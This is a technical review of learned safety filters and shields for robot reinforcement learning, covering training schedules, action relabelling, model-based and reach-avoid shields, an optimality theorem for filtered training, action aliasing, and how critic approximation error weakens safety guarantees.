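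On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact set computed by a grid program and was much larger than the sets defined by two hand-designed functions. The learned filter and the two hand-designed ones each prevented failure in all 20 of their test runs, so the learned filter's advantage was that it let the pendulum move more freely.

The larger test used a simulated Unitree Go2 that had to walk forwards while an adversary pushed it with up to 50 N. Oh and colleagues ran 50 trials with each controller:

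| Controller | Trials without failure |
|---|---|
| Main policy alone | 16% |
| Value switch | 38% |
| Smooth filter | 100% |

The switch alternated so often between the two policies that the robot made little progress. Oh and colleagues think the switch failed because it intervenes late, which leaves no room to correct the critic's errors. The smooth filter intervenes earlier, so it can still use later steps to compensate for a moderate error.

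Two features of the test favour the smooth filter. The switch is defined with a threshold of zero, although a slightly higher threshold had prevented failures from late overrides in the earlier ISAACS experiments. The adversary in the trials was also the same disturbance policy that the smooth filter uses for its predictions, so the filter could predict how the robot would be pushed. A different adversary might cause failures that did not occur in these trials, and even against this one, 50 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

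## Switching between the two policies during training

The filters in the previous section use a critic that has finished training. A designer may also want a filter while the main policy is still learning, because the policy makes most of its mistakes then. But the critic has had little training at that point either, so it approves and rejects actions more or less at random.

The shield also affects what the critic can learn, because the program only records states that the robot visits. Suppose the critic wrongly gives a wide doorway a value of −0.2. The shield turns the robot away whenever it approaches, so the program never records a safe passage and the error can persist. If the critic instead gives a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, the robot crashes and training on the recording corrects the critic. Giving the shield full control too early can therefore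 leave false alarms uncorrected, but if the switch comes too late, the critic has to learn from crashes that the shield could have prevented.

### Raising trust in the shield step by step

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) train a robot to find its way through rooms with obstacles using camera images. Training has two stages. In the first, called Sim, the robot learns in a simulator and collisions don't matter. The second, called Lab, represents a test site where they do.

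The program repeats the following steps in the first stage:

1. With probability ρ, the shield policy chooses the action. Otherwise the main policy chooses it.
2. With probability ε, the shield checks this action and replaces it if its safety value is below the threshold.
3. The robot executes the action. The program stores the step, including both the proposed and the executed action, in a replay buffer that the two policies share.
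4. At regular intervals, the program draws stored steps at random and updates both policies and their critics.
5. Over time, the program lowers ρ towards 0 and raises ε towards 1.

The two policies can share a buffer because both use a learning method that can train on steps taken by any policy. The shield's critic can learn from the main policy's reckless driving, and the main policy can learn from the shield policy's evasive manoeuvres.

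In simple rooms with a few blocks and cylinders, ρ starts at 1 and halves every 25,000 steps, while 1 − ε starts at 1 and halves every 50,000 steps. This gives the following shares:

| Training step | Shield policy chooses | Main policy chooses, shield checks | Main policy chooses, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 70% | 23% |
| 200,000 | 0.4% | 93% | 6% |

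The main policy explores fairly freely early in training, then acts almost entirely under the shield's supervision. By the end of the first stage, it has learned to work with the shield used in the second.

The safety critic's discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.999 in the simple rooms and to 0.99 in furnished ones. The robot chooses ten actions per second, so at 0.8 the critic accounts for only about the next half second. A low discount factor makes states look safer than they are, but this does less harm at this point because ε is also low and the program rarely relies on the critic.

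When the shield overrides the main policy, the two critics learn from the same step but with different actions. The shield's critic uses the executed action, because with the proposed one it would learn, for example, that driving at a table leads to a safe state. The main policy's critic uses the proposed action, so it learns what happens when the main policy proposes it. Hsu and colleagues call this action relabelling.

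In the second stage, the shield checks every action. The networks no longer change, but the main policy also takes as input a random vector drawn at the start of each episode. Different vectors lead to different routes around obstacles, and second-stage training shifts the distribution of vectors towards those that work well in the new rooms. This setup also allows a statistical bound on performance in unseen rooms. Because the safety critic stays fixed, second-stage training does not correct its mistakes.

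### What the schedule achieved

Hsu and colleagues tested five versions of the second stage, all of them simulated. The table gives the reduction in safety violations relative to earlier safe-learning methods, matching figures to settings in the order in which the paper introduces them:

| Second-stage setting | Reduction in training | Reduction in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Same simple rooms as in the first stage | 77% | 38% |
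| Higher minimum speeds | 4% | 26% |
| Robot must also face a given direction at the goal | 76% | 54% |
| More densely furnished rooms | 62% | 34% |
| Realistic room layouts | 23% | 28% |

The advantage in training almost disappeared when the robot had to move faster. A likely reason is that a safety value is only valid for the motion it was trained on.

These are relative reductions, and the remaining risk was considerable. In the realistic rooms, the robot still collided in about 21% of test runs, compared with 29% for SQRL, one of the earlier methods, and 63% for a policy without a shield.

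When Hsu and colleagues skipped the first stage, pre-training, violations in the second stage rose by 60%, 11% and 65% in the three simple-room settings. Skipping the second stage instead increased the share of unsuccessful test runs by 16%, 8% and 14%.

They also held ρ or ε fixed throughout the first stage. With either at 0, the robot had far more collisions than with the gradual schedule, and with ε = 0 the collisions continued at a constant rate. With either at 1, it had only about half as many collisions as with the schedule but explored too little. At ρ = 1 the main policy never acts, and it performed very poorly in the simple rooms. At ε = 1 the shield checks every action from the beginning, which made little difference to success in the simple rooms but slowed learning in the furnished ones. The gradual schedule therefore matters most when the task is hard to explore.

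### Learning from near misses

Two of the earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, also train a safety critic alongside the main policy. Srinivasan and colleagues published SQRL in 2020, and Thananjeyan and colleagues published Recovery RL in 2021. Both critics learn from binary labels, which are 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. In the version that Hsu and colleagues tested, the estimated risk is

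R(s,a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × min over a′ of R(s′,a′)

When the risk is too high, SQRL draws new actions from the main policy until the critic accepts one, while Recovery RL switches to a separate shield policy.

Suppose a robot passes a table three times, at distances of 1 m, 20 cm and 1 cm. The binary label is 0 each time, so a risk critic learns nothing about the table until the robot hits it. A critic trained on the safety margin receives 1, 0.2 and 0.01, and learns from the third pass that the robot was almost in the failure set. When Hsu and colleagues plotted the learned values, the risk critics marked only thin strips beside the obstacles as unsafe and missed some dangerous regions entirely. The margin-based critic marked wider regions, with values that changed gradually, so its shield had more time to steer the robot away.

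The threshold for a risk critic is also harder to choose, because the risk depends on the discount factor γ. If a collision is unavoidable and 20 steps away, the formula gives a risk of 0.82 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger an override in the first case but not in the second. The safety value also depends on the discount factor, but its threshold has a physical meaning, roughly the clearance the designer wants to keep.

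The comparison favours margins partly because a simulator can supply the distance to the nearest obstacle at every step. A real robot would have to measure that distance, but a bump sensor is enough for a binary label. Binary labels also avoid the averaging problem that margins have when outcomes are random.

### Thresholds and real rooms

A threshold of zero during second-stage training led to more violations than thresholds of 0.05 or 0.10, and the resulting policies also did worst in later tests. Hsu and colleagues conclude that weak shielding lets the main policy learn aggressive driving.

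More caution is not always better, though. In the realistic rooms, the average success rate in tests was 0.678 with a threshold of 0.05, 0.786 with 0.10 and 0.762 with 0.15. In one run at 0.15, the shield policy steered the robot away from the goal, apparently because the space beside it was too tight, and towards a wall it could not escape. The shield policy can slow the robot to 0.2 m/s but can't stop it, so an unnecessary override can move the robot into a worse position.

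The team then tested the trained policies on a four-legged Ghost Robotics Spirit at ten places in a university building, with three runs per place:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| SQRL | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| No shield | 13 | 0 | 17 |

All three unfinished runs were in one cluttered room, where the shield, with a threshold of 0.10, kept turning the robot away from the centre. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot reached the goal. The difference between runs with and without the shield is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The difference between 4 and 10 collisions is less certain, especially because the runs came in groups of three from the same place. The real robot did no learning in these trials, so the evidence for fewer violations during training comes entirely from simulation.

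### What the main policy learns from an override

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out a weakness of relabelling. If an untrained shield lets through some unsafe actions that earn high rewards, the main policy may get stuck proposing them. Treating later overrides as part of the environment does not solve this.

Suppose the robot is facing a table. The main policy proposes driving on, but the shield makes the robot turn, which earns a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state worth 5 after discounting. The main policy's critic can process this step in several ways:

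| Rule | Value of driving on | Value of turning |
|---|---|---|
| Update only the executed action | unchanged, for example 6 | 5.2 |
| Relabelling | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Relabelling with a penalty of 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Zero for rejected actions | 0 | 5.2 |

Under the first rule, an old overestimate remains, so the main policy keeps proposing to hit the table. Relabelling corrects the estimate but gives both proposals the same value, because they have the same result. This is harmless while the shield works. But the more unsafe actions the main policy proposes, the more likely an imperfect critic is to misjudge one, and the policy will be dangerous without the shield.

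Goodall and Belardinelli use the last rule. When their shield rejects an action, the program moves that action's value towards zero, executes the shield policy's action and learns from that as well. The rule needs rewards that are never negative, because otherwise a safe action's value could be below zero, making the rejected action seem better. The penalty in the third row comes from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the distance between the proposed and the executed action from the reward. A small correction therefore reduces the reward only slightly, while the zero rule treats every rejection the same.

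### What the shield knows at the start

In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the safety of early training depends on prior knowledge. Its shield allows an action if the probability of ever failing afterwards is below a limit, assuming the shield policy then takes control. According to the paper, Recovery RL's critic instead assesses the combination of both policies, so it can reject an action because of risks that the main policy would take later. The version of Recovery RL that Hsu and colleagues tested already assumed the safest next action, so this objection does not explain its weaker results in their tests.

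RECREG has three modes for problems with finitely many states:

- In the exact mode, the program knows all transition probabilities and computes the shield before training. The safety limit holds from the first episode.
- In the model-based mode, it estimates the transition probabilities from recorded steps and uses them to compute the risk of each action over a fixed number of future steps.
- In the model-free mode, it learns the risk directly with a critic, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

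The theorem's guarantee for the model-based mode applies only after the program has tried every action in every state about (H/ε′)² × |S| times, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Here H is the number of steps the program looks ahead, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, this is about 100 million tries of each action in each state, so the guarantee does not cover early training.

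A small version of Pac-Man with a required safety probability of 0.99 shows the differences well. The figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs:

| Mode | Safety probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Model-based | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| Model-free | 0.894 | 0.912 |

The model-based shield was nearly safe enough but prevented almost all progress, while the model-free shield allowed progress but missed the safety target by a wide margin. Across nine tasks in small finite worlds, both learning modes met the target by the end of training in all four that required a safety probability of 0.95 or 0.96. Each still missed it in four of the five that required 0.99, mostly by about two percentage points or less.

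### Letting trust depend on the state

In Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, ε is the same for every state, although a critic may be reliable in the middle of a room and unreliable in a corner that the robot has never visited. Eisele and colleagues distinguish between such states in their method, Dyna-SAuR. They train the filter entirely inside a learned model of the environment, and the filter must avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain.

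The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state. Where they have seen enough data, their predictions agree. Where they disagree strongly, the program treats the model as unreliable. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Train the model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the filter on simulated runs inside the model. Each safe and certain step earns a reward of 1, and leaving the safe and certain region incurs a large penalty and ends the run. Training stops when further practice no longer makes the test runs longer.
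3. Train the main policy in the model and the real environment, with the filter active in both.
4. Add the new real steps to the data and start again with untrained policies.

New data extend the region in which the model is reliable, so the next filter can permit more. The doorway from the beginning of this section would be off limits at first, but drives near it could reduce the model's uncertainty enough for the filter to allow the next metre. Training also penalizes the filter for being restrictive, because it could otherwise satisfy its objective by forbidding nearly everything.

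The program often starts simulated runs shortly before a point where the previous filter failed, when a correction may still be possible. Failures increased without this and a similar emphasis on high-reward runs.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. During training, Dyna-SAuR failed at least 100 times less often than the three methods they compared it with, which included PPO-Lagrangian. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of the ten training runs. It earned the highest reward of the safe-learning methods on the cart task and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker, but a model-based method with no safety mechanism earned more on both.

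The method needs an initial set of real data. The comparison methods started with a similar set, and the failure counts exclude any failures while this data was being collected. On the walker, performance soon stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of extending the reliable region when there are many state variables. Safety in the real environment also depends on the model being accurate wherever its networks agree, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

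### Training without any violations

Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and guarantee no violations at any point in training. Their method, RLBUS, starts with one or more simple, hand-designed backup policies. Each keeps the system inside a small invariant set, called a backup set. A neural network then learns an additional backup policy.

Like a rollout filter, the shield simulates what would happen instead of relying on a critic, but it tries every backup policy, each for a fixed time T. A state counts as safe if at least one of these simulations avoids failure and ends in a backup set. In the sign convention used here, the score of a backup policy is

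min{ lowest safety margin between now and T, margin inside the backup set at T }

and the state's value is the highest of these scores. In practice, the program uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which let it build a control barrier function and change the main policy's action as little as possible.

For the braking car, the backup set could contain every state in which the car is stopped in front of the wall, and the hand-designed policy could brake at 2.5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car then needs 20 m to stop. An untrained network might accelerate into the wall in the simulation, but it does no harm because the shield can still use the hand-designed policy. If the network later learns to brake at 5 m/s², its simulation succeeds from 10 m away, and the shield lets the main policy drive much closer to the wall. The car can therefore explore more as the network improves, without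 depending on an untested network.

Changing the network can also shrink the region the network covers, so exploration during training starts from states that the hand-designed policies already cover. Near a backup set, the network's output blends smoothly into that of the hand-designed policy. Inside the set, the hand-designed policy takes over completely so that the system stays there.

The simulation checks the margin only at discrete times, so the system could fail between checks. Rabiee and Safari add a buffer equal to half the largest possible drop in the margin between checks. For a car moving at 10 m/s and checked every tenth of a second, the buffer is about half a metre.

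The guarantee requires an exact model of the system without disturbances, at least one working backup policy, and a starting state from which that policy succeeds. These assumptions are much stronger than those of Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which needs no equations of motion. The demonstration used an inverted pendulum, which is easy to model accurately. For a walking robot in a furnished room, the engineer would have to solve a large part of the safety problem before training.

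### Getting back to the start

Training on a real robot also requires a way to reset it before each episode. In the furnished rooms, the second stage of Sim-to-Lab-to-Real took 3 million steps. At ten steps per second and no more than 200 steps per episode, this amounts to 83 hours of driving and at least 15,000 episodes. A simulator resets the robot instantly, but in a real room someone would have to carry it back. Hsu and colleagues list automatic resets among the things that would help university laboratories train at this scale.

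A reach-avoid shield can provide such resets if its target is the starting area. Its value is non-negative only where the robot can return to the start without failing on the way. During an episode, the shield rejects actions that would prevent the return, and at the end the shield policy drives the robot back. The discounted reach-avoid value is conservative, which suits early training, when γ is low. Errors in the network can still make the shield override too late, and the robot must be able to remain safe in the starting area after it arrives.

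This requirement is stricter than avoiding failure. The shield would not let a car that can't reverse leave its starting place, even on an empty road. A robot whose task is to push a box into a corner may be unable to pull it out again, so the shield would forbid the task if the box has to be back in place for the next episode.

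## Whether a shield costs the main policy performance

A shield restricts the main policy's actions, so many researchers expect it to lower the reward the policy can earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to two concerns. Hard constraints during training may interfere with learning, and a policy that doesn't account for the shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, which causes chatter. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds that a filter usually picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, regardless of how that action affects the task later.

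Consider a robot that has to cross a gap. Jumping earns a return of 10 on average but sometimes ends in a fall. Taking a ramp earns 7, and waiting earns 2. A shield replaces every rejected action with waiting:

| Proposal | No shield | Shield rejects only the jump | Shield also rejects the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10, with some falls | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A main policy trained without a shield learns to jump. If an engineer adds the shield afterwards, the policy still proposes the jump, but the robot waits instead and the return drops to 2. When the policy is trained with the shield in place, proposing the jump earns only 2, so it learns to take the ramp, which earns 7. This is 3 less than the unshielded return of 10, but the safety requirement accounts for the whole difference, because no safe policy can earn more than 7. The shield in the last column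 rejects a safe action, which lowers the return by another 5.

### The shield as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They begin with a safety-critical decision process, in which the goal is to maximise the expected return among policies with zero probability of ever entering the failure set. If outcomes are random, an action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set.

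A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and outputs the action φ(s,a) that the system executes. It has two properties everywhere in the maximal safe set:

- φ(s,a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s,a) = a.

The filtered decision process is the same task with this filter moved into the environment. The main policy proposes an action a, and the environment returns the next state and reward that φ(s,a) produces. The learning program stores a with that outcome, as in the relabelling described in the previous section. It needs no information about the filter and no extra reward term.

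### Why the best return stays the same

The best return in the filtered process equals the best return of any safe policy. The proof has two steps:

1. Run any policy through the filter. The executed actions amount to a policy of their own, which is safe because φ outputs only safe actions. It earns exactly what the original policy earns in the filtered process. So nothing in the filtered process can earn more than the best safe policy.
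2. Now take any safe policy. It proposes only safe actions, so the filter changes none of them, and the policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. So the filtered process offers at least the return of the best safe policy.

The second step works only because the filter uses the maximal safe set. From any state outside that set, every policy has some probability of failing. A policy that might leave the set is therefore not safe, so the filter never blocks an action that a safe policy would take.

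The same reasoning covers nearly optimal policies. If a trained policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the optimum, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy whose return is within ε of the best safe return. This holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. A poor substitute lowers the return from proposing an unsafe action, but the best policy doesn't need to propose one.

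Training in the filtered process is also safe, by the same induction as for any exact shield. Oh and colleagues further show that the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards, so any algorithm that provably converges on such processes converges on this one, provided it still meets conditions such as trying every proposal often enough.

The theorem assumes that:

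- the filter is perfect and does not change during training;
- every training episode starts in the maximal safe set;
- rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the system's behaviour change over time;
- the same filter checks the policy at deployment.

A neural shield does not meet the first condition. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real's gradual schedule would not meet it even with an exact critic, because the shield checks a growing share of the actions. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a learned filter, but state that it guarantees nothing about the controller they deploy.

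*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots with perfect filters. If neither robot can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The result does not cover an opponent that might use an unsafe policy.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

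The main policy learned with SAC behind either a value switch or a rollout filter. The rollout filter accepted an action if the simulated robot could then come almost to a stop within 100 steps. The baselines were plain SAC, whose training episodes ended at a violation, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which trains under a cost budget. Each method had five training runs, and the comparison covers 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

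With the rollout filter, the robot committed no violations in any run of either task. The value switch allowed some violations because its critic is approximate, but fewer than either baseline. In the Goal task, the two filtered policies ended with nearly the same return, at least as high as plain SAC's. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout filter earned clearly more than all the others, including CPO after it converged.

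The theorem does not imply that a filtered policy will beat an unfiltered one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped the policy learn faster. High rewards in the Circle task require high speed, which makes an unfiltered robot more likely to hit the wall. The filter kept the training data on useful driving. Filtering did not hurt performance in these two tasks, but the experiment can't show that the policies reached the best safe return, because that value isn't known for either task.

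The comparison also leaves out the work of making the shield. The shield policy trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the main policy used in the Goal task. The violation counts cover only the main policy's training. The thresholds of the value switch (0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle) came from a search for values that gave high returns and few violations. This extra work is easier to justify if one shield serves several main policies.

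### A shield that forbids too much

A sharper test needs a system whose best safe return is known. Zhang and colleagues used a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. The reward drew the point towards places outside the permitted stretch, so the best safe policy had to go right up to the edge. They trained main policies through several filters and compared them with the exact solution:

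| Controller | Return | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Policy trained through the learned FAITH filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Policy trained through a simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through a simplified filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

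With the exact filter, the policy came within 0.03 of the best safe return, consistent with the theorem. The learned filter reduced the return by about 0.6%. The simplified filter uses a model in which the point can change its speed instantly. In the cautious setting, it reduced the return by 10% and still allowed a few violations. In the loose setting, the policy got a higher return than any safe controller could, but only by violating the constraint in every episode.

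FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the filter and the main policy at the same time, so the filter keeps changing while the policy learns. When they froze the finished filter and trained a new main policy through it, the results were similar, so the changing filter did little harm in these tests.

They also trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk near areas it must not enter. With the filter, it kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return, while the share of safe episodes rose from 80.4% to 99.95%. When each episode began with a push, the share rose from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the return fell by 35% because the robot would let itself fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The theorem allows such losses because it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall.

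### Many proposals, one executed action

Even if the best policy is still available, the learning algorithm has to find it. A filter makes this harder by giving many proposed actions the same outcome. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

Suppose a car will hit a wall if it steers more than 10° to the right, and a filter reduces any larger angle to 10°. Proposals of 15°, 30° and 45° then lead to the same next state and the same reward. If the best angle is 4° and the policy proposes 30°, an accurate critic assigns the same value to every nearby angle. The critic's gradient is zero there, so it doesn't change the policy, and the car keeps steering at 10°. If an action has several components, the filter removes the gradient only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the set of safe actions.

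The damage depends on where the training program puts the filter. In the filtered decision process, the filter is part of the environment, and the critic has to learn the flat region from data. The program can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best return. But in the second arrangement, the calculated change is exactly zero in the blocked direction, so the gradient always vanishes there. In the first, a critic that has learned the flat region imperfectly may still have a usable slope.

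Experiments compared placing the filter in the environment with placing it inside the policy on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's temperature and electricity costs. With TD3, an actor-critic method that trains a deterministic policy, placing the filter in the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several TD3 runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which trains a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, the two arrangements produced identical updates, as the theory predicts.

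A common remedy is a correction penalty like the one in Dyna-SAuR, here with the squared distance and a weight w:

r(s, φ(s,a)) − w‖a − φ(s,a)‖²

For the steering car, a proposal of 30° now scores worse than one of 15°, so the gradient points back towards the safe angles. With a perfect filter, the penalty does not change the best achievable return, because the best safe policy triggers no corrections and so incurs no penalty, however large w is. In practice w matters, because a policy that explores near the boundary triggers corrections by accident and may learn to stay too far from it.

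With A2C, the penalty improved returns substantially on the pendulum and the drone and slightly in the building, but slightly reduced them in the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. Similar remedies helped TD3 with the filter inside the policy, which then usually matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment. However, training took 3 to 12 times as long.

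### How fast the main policy learns

The theorem doesn't cover the speed of learning, which shields have increased in some cases and reduced in others. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted region. Their filter uses a model to plan 20 steps ahead and finds the smallest correction that still lets the drone reach a known safe set. They also used the filter to choose safe starting states.

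With both measures, the drone reached a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 40% of the steps that ordinary training needed. But with all the changes in place, including a penalty on corrections, each step took about five times as long to compute, so in a fast simulator the filtered policy needed roughly twice the computing time to reach that return. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real drone, where each flight takes time and a crash costs money. During training, 0.22% of the filtered steps violated a constraint, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training.

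In Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, by contrast, a shield that checked every action from the start slowed learning in furnished rooms. A plausible explanation is that a shield speeds up learning if unsafe actions mostly waste time, but slows learning if it also keeps the policy out of places it needs to explore.

### Adding the shield late or taking it away

The requirement to use the same filter in training and at deployment turns out to matter a great deal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues evaluated each of their trained policies with and without the filter:

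| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty on violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained without the filter lost return when it was added. With the filter active, policies trained through it had a return 7% higher than those trained ordinarily, but only 2% higher than those trained with a well-chosen penalty on violations. On a real drone, the gains were 20% and just over 1%, measured over five flights per policy.

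Adding a filter late can cost much more than this. In a Safety Gymnasium task similar to Circle, Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 19.2 for a main policy trained through the filter and 9.0 for one that was not. Wu and colleagues had simulated four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to cross a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The table shows what happened when they added their learned filter to finished policies:

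| Policy | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and deployed with the filter | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episodes ended at violations, no filter | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added after training | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no filter | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, filter added after training | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In a symmetric version of the game, adding the filter made the finished policies safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter often intervenes and disrupts their play. The filter was also imperfect, since even the policy trained with it committed a violation in about one game in eight. Wu and colleagues leave the theory of imperfect filters open.

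*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on what a fixed policy can lose when a filter is added:

loss ≤ √2 γ A √δ / (1−γ)²

A is the largest amount by which a single action can raise or lower the policy's expected return, and δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's distribution of actions. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, it permits a loss of 1,400, although the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. The bound also requires δ to be finite, so it does not apply to a filter that moves a whole range of a continuous policy's proposals to a single action.

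Adding the filter only after training also explains why the policy with an exact runtime filter fell short of the best safe return in the exact calculation from *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. According to the theorem, training the policy through the same filter could have closed the gap.

Removing the filter is worse for performance. With a correction penalty of 0.1, the drone's return fell from 212.6 to 11.2. Action aliasing explains the drop, because when the filter always turns unsafe proposals into safe actions, training does little to discourage those proposals. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which compares several kinds of filter and calls them run time assurance, concludes that training with one "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

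A penalty of 10 preserved the drone's average return without the filter, although the results varied widely between runs. But every policy in the comparison, including those trained with the largest penalties, violated the safety constraints without the filter.

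## What approximation error does to the guarantee

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume an exact safety value, a shield policy that achieves this value and a correct model. A trained shield meets these assumptions only approximately. It can therefore accept a false-safe state, which has a non-negative learned value even though failure is unavoidable.

### Four ways to brake too late

In the example of the car and the wall, the car travels at 10 m/s, its brakes should slow it by 5 m/s², and the shield uses a threshold of zero. If everything is exact, the shield lets the car come within 10 m of the wall before it brakes. Each row of the table introduces a single error:

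| Source of error | Example | Closest distance accepted | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Value 1 m too high everywhere | 9 m | 10 m | 3.2 m/s |
| Discounting | Exact solution for γ = 0.99 | 9.3 m | 10 m | 2.6 m/s |
| Shield policy | Brakes at only 4 m/s² | 10 m | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Dynamics | Wet road limits braking to 2.5 m/s² | 10 m | 20 m | 7.1 m/s |

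Because of the critic's error, the car at 9 m has a learned value of 0 but a true value of −1 m. The shield accepts this state, even though full braking from there ends in a collision at about 3.2 m/s. A threshold of 1 m prevents the crash because the shield then keeps the car at least 10 m away.

The weak shield policy needs a threshold of 2.5 m and the wet road needs one of 10 m. At 20 m/s the thresholds rise to 10 m and 40 m, so one tuned at low speed can fail at high speed. Longer training can reduce the critic's error and a higher γ reduces the error from discounting, but neither helps on a wet road if all the training data came from a dry one.

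### What a bound on the critic's error achieves

Let V̂(s) be the learned value, and suppose that it differs from V(s) by at most e in every state. If the shield accepts an action only when the next state s′ has V̂(s′) ≥ e, then

V(s′) ≥ V̂(s′) − e ≥ 0

Every accepted action therefore keeps the system in the maximal safe set. The shield may reject harmless actions, but only those that lead to states with a true value below 2e.

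*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives a formal bound on the error of a neural value function. The bound has to hold in every state, so testing a sample of states can't establish it. Moving the threshold up or down by this bound gives one set that lies inside the true set and another that contains it.

The threshold covers the actions that the shield accepts, but not the ones that it substitutes. Suppose the shield policy always moves to the next state with the highest learned value. Call this state ŝ, and call the truly best next state s*. Then

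V(ŝ) ≥ V̂(ŝ) − e ≥ V̂(s*) − e ≥ V(s*) − 2e

The outer two inequalities follow from the error bound, and the middle one holds because ŝ has the highest learned value. The true value never falls under the best action, so V(s*) ≥ V(s). The shield policy can therefore lose up to 2e of true value in one step and up to another 2e in the next.

Suppose the critic's error is at most e = 0.1 m and the robot starts in a state with a true value of 1 m. At each step, one action preserves the true value, but the critic underestimates the resulting state by 0.1 m. Another action lowers the true value by 0.19 m, but the critic overestimates the resulting state by 0.1 m. At the first step, the learned values are 0.90 m and 0.91 m, so the policy takes the worse action. If it does this at every step, the true value is negative after six steps.

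Raising the threshold to e + 2ke lets the shield policy act for k steps before the true value can become negative. That is enough if the robot reaches a safe resting state within k steps, but not if it has to keep its balance indefinitely. The true value can decline gradually when the critic's errors vary between neighbouring states, because the critic may then rank actions incorrectly. A critic that is exactly 1 m too high everywhere doesn't cause this decline, because it still ranks the actions correctly.

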